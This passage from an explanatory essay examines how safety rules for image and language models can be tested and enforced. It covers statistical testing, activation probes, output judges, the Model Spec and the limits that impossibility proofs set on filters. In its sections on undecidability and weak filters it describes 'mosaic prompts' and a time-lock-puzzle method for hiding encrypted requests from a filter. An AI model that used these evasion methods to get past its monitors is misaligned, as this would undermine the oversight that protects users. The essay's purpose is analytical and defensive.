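or 2,995 clean pictures for one prompt. A prompt with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, would still fail this test 78 percent of the time, because at least one harmful picture would probably turn up. Allowing one harmful picture makes the test less strict, but it raises the number of samples to about 4,700.

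Testing one prompt for each pair of words would require generating about 706 billion pictures. People create 4 billion a week with OpenAI's tools, so making that many would take them more than three years.

The judge's errors matter more at such low rates. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pictures, it will raise about 30 false alarms in a clean set of 2,995, and people will have to review them. If it misses half of the harmful pictures, the operator needs twice as many samples to support the same claim.

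The result also no longer applies when the model changes. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 says that its findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts and to the models and safeguards evaluated. The card describes a move from matching categories of content towards "outcome-based evaluation" of the real risk of harmful output. That is a step towards a rule over outcomes, although OpenAI reports averages over many prompts and doesn't mention a limit for each one. Low rates are also hard to compare. In the card's results, 1.93 percent of violent prompts led to an unsafe picture reaching the user with the older product and 0.64 percent with one of the new models, but this threefold difference wasn't statistically significant.

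An operator could reduce the cost by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the prompt. Its labels would come from what the model drew rather than from annotators' judgments of the words, so it could learn which prompts produce the accident pictures. But it would have to generalize to prompts nobody had sampled, and the operator would need new labels for each new model.

### Reading the model's internal state

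A rule can also apply to the values a model computes during generation. Let $z$ be the vector of these values at some stage. A simple rule stops generation if $w \cdot z > \tau$, where the weights $w$ come from labelled examples and $\tau$ is a threshold.

This approach seems promising for content that the model adds without being asked. To draw a sexualised figure in an accident scene, the model has to compute a representation of one, perhaps in the early steps that determine the layout. A rule that detected the figure there could stop the generation before anyone saw the picture, whichever word had led to it.

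The approach is less promising for harmful combinations. The model has to represent the syringe and the powder to draw them, but it doesn't have to represent drug use. Zhang and colleagues found no separate unsafe region in CLIP's vectors. A rule could look for both objects at once, but somebody would have to list the pairs again.

A multimodal language model can detect a hazard, such as a red traffic light, and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. An internal rule that used the earlier detection signal directly might raise an alarm in some of these cases.

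Outsiders can't verify a safety rule written over associations in a commercial system unless the company gives them access to the model. The developer has to retest the weights after every round of training, because the same values may no longer represent the same thing. If the model is open, a user can remove the rule.

### Judging the finished output

An operator can apply a safety rule to finished outputs without predicting the associations that produce them, but must then judge what each output means and whether the context makes it acceptable.

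OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains rules of this kind. It prohibits erotica and extreme gore except in appropriate contexts such as science, history, news or art. The rule applies to text, pictures and sound, including "violent visceral noises", so it could cover a recorded scream that has no words for a keyword filter to match. Similar exceptions allow factual discussion of extremism and critical discussion of hateful material.

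Another rule in the same document allows a model to write a persuasive political speech for the general public, but not one that exploits the characteristics of a particular group. The speech and the choice of audience may each be acceptable alone, but the rule forbids combining them.

Context is unreliable because the user often supplies it, and anyone can type that a picture is for a nursing textbook. The *Model Spec* warns, in a note on one of its political examples, that if a model wrote persuasion tailored to the person asking, people could pretend to be whoever they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI therefore allows no exceptions for context with some content. For example, a model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even in answer to a historical question.

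Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution for its Claude models. It prefers judgement in context to fixed rules, and says Claude should not mistake a request for a harmful one because of "superficial features". But it says Claude should refuse serious help with biological weapons even if the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high.

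A simple calculation explains why the two kinds of rule can coexist. Let $q$ be the share of people making a request who would misuse the result, $H$ the harm that each of them would do, and $B$ the benefit to each of the others. Refusal is better when

$$qH > (1-q)B$$

If the harm $H$ is a million times the benefit, refusal is better even if only one person in a million would misuse the result. No explanation a user types can establish that the chance of misuse is lower than that. For a picture of a syringe and white powder, $H$ is far smaller, so it is reasonable to decide based on context.

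Companies still need judges that can apply these rules. Detectors trained on known harmful combinations caught a smaller share of new ones, so tests of a judge must include combinations that are new to it. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, is developing tests for risks that appear only when text and pictures combine, and is adapting its tests to other languages and cultures.

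### Undecidable programs, codes and mosaics

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that checks on the meaning of a language model's inputs and outputs have limits that better classifiers can't remove. Its argument from undecidability concerns programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. If someone took a program that doesn't delete files and added an instruction to delete them as soon as it finishes, the checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

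It follows that no filter can recognise every harmful program that a model might receive or write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It is even less relevant to pictures, because a picture is a fixed grid of pixels that doesn't run, and an image generator stops after a set number of steps. An operator can always find out what a prompt produces by generating the picture, although somebody still has to judge it.

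Their next result does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Suppose a rule allows some texts and forbids others. For any allowed text $x$, some code turns a forbidden text $y$ into $x$. A filter that receives only $x$ can't distinguish it from a disguised $y$, so the rule must forbid $x$ too. The rule therefore has to allow everything or forbid everything.

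This worst case matters little for most pictures, because a scrambled image means nothing to people without the key. But a meme that only one group understands works similarly, as a code whose key is the group's knowledge, and a filter without that knowledge detects only two harmless objects. Glukhov and colleagues note that the proof doesn't strictly apply to a check that also has access to the user's prompt.

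They also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user requests permitted parts in separate conversations and assembles them into a forbidden whole. Their example is malicious software built from individually harmless functions. No check on single outputs can prevent this, because the whole never appears in any one of them. Even if a filter allows only two different outputs, the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 requests.

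Harmful combinations in a single picture are easier to deal with than mosaics, which users assemble from separately generated parts. A prompt for a syringe and white powder puts both in the same image, where a check can find them together. Someone who generates two pictures and pastes them together avoids the check, but the model has then contributed little to the harm. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user of a mosaic has to know how the parts fit together, and that a model that supplies only letters of the alphabet reveals nothing new. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring would probably detect 16,000 strange requests from one account.

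### When the filter is weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a fast filter can't protect every slower, more powerful language model.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only after a long computation.
2. A language model normally makes random choices as it writes. The attacker has one write an innocent-looking prompt, but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. These look random as well, so the prompt reads like any other.
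3. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The puzzle is to calculate $r^{2^t} \bmod n$, the remainder after division by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two primes. Without knowing the primes, the solver has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, one after another. The attacker chose the primes $p$ and $q$, and can first reduce the exponent to

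$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The attacker instead divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4 = 16$. This shortcut is still quick with very large primes and billions of squarings.

The theorem proves only that such a model can exist. The model in the proof searches its prompts for hidden requests, which an ordinary image generator has no reason to do. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals during use. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by arguing that anyone with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. This defence is weaker for image generators, because a language model that judges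 prompts can't necessarily generate images, so an operator may have good reason to run a filter as large as the generator.

They defend the artificial construction by noting that contrived weaknesses have become real before. A flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, once seemed a theoretical curiosity, but in 2016 attackers used it to steal more than $60 million. A model with a planted backdoor is perhaps the closest existing counterpart to their target model, since it also responds to a signal that a filter may not recognise.

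A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. Such a filter fails if the attacker can embed the request like a watermark that survives rewriting.

Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model. In their proof, a puzzle in the output hides the harm, and only the output's effects in the world reveal it. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is easy to recognise in a bloody accident scene and hard to recognise in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Harmful combinations fall in between, because they are obvious to people who know the reference but may mean nothing to others.

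Neither paper rules out a filter that stops 99 percent of the harmful pictures people actually try to make. Both are about whether a filter can withstand every possible attack, and only tests can show how well it handles ordinary use. They also don't rule out safeguards inside the model, which Glukhov and colleagues didn't analyse but doubt could offer guarantees. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't ensure safety, which is a reason to build judgement into the model.

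### Better judges, better data or rules about use

Strong reasoning models make attractive judges because they don't need a list of combinations. They can use general knowledge to work out why two objects are offensive together, and an operator can explain a new meme to them in a sentence. Large multimodal models recognised most of the picture sets that are harmful only as a whole, far more than a conventional moderation service did. If most of the remaining errors come from poor reasoning, better models should remove them.

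OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts part of this argument. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects such as mathematics, where success is objective. But intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority, and a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what they intend or how they will use the result. OpenAI also wants written rules so that people can debate them, which they can't do if the only instruction is to be "helpful and safe".

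Disagreement between people limits any judge, however intelligent. The participants and professional raters in *Adversarial Nibbler* disagreed so widely about bias that no judge could have satisfied both groups. Researchers could more easily test whether a judge makes errors because it lacks information, by telling it the intended use and audience of each picture and measuring how many of its errors disappear.

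Others propose changing the training data. If the model adds sexualised women to accident scenes because of its training pictures, changing those pictures addresses the cause. The change also stays with an open model after release, when users can switch off every external filter, although they can undo some of it with further training. Compliance with a data rule, such as Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children out of collections with adult sexual content, can also be checked before training begins.

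For associations in general, Qu and Xie consider it intractable to balance a collection over all combinations of concepts. A caption with ten different concepts contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If such captions were perfectly arranged, including every pair of the paper's 21,718 words 100 times would take about 524 million of them, not much more than LAION-400M has. Including every group of three 100 times would take 1.4 trillion, about 2,700 times as many. Real captions couldn't be arranged this efficiently, so even covering the pairs would take far more. Qu and Xie instead call for new algorithms and architectures that handle unfamiliar combinations better. That might reduce unwanted additions, but it would also make a model better at drawing a harmful combination on request.

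The remaining position is that harm depends on what people do with a picture and who sees it, so no technical rule can determine whether a picture is harmful. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the head of model behaviour at OpenAI explained that the company didn't ban swastikas outright from its 2025 image generator because they can appear in educational or cultural contexts, and a complete ban could prevent valuable discussion. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused to make a person look heavier or more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive.

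If the harm in a picture depends on how it is used, the rule should apply where it is used. An image service usually doesn't know whether a picture will appear in a history lesson or in messages to a Jewish colleague, but a social network can know who receives it and whether that person has complained, which is the kind of context Meta requires for veiled threats. Waiting to see how a picture is used would be too late, however, for sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever sees them, and for intimate fakes of real people, which can do damage as soon as they exist.
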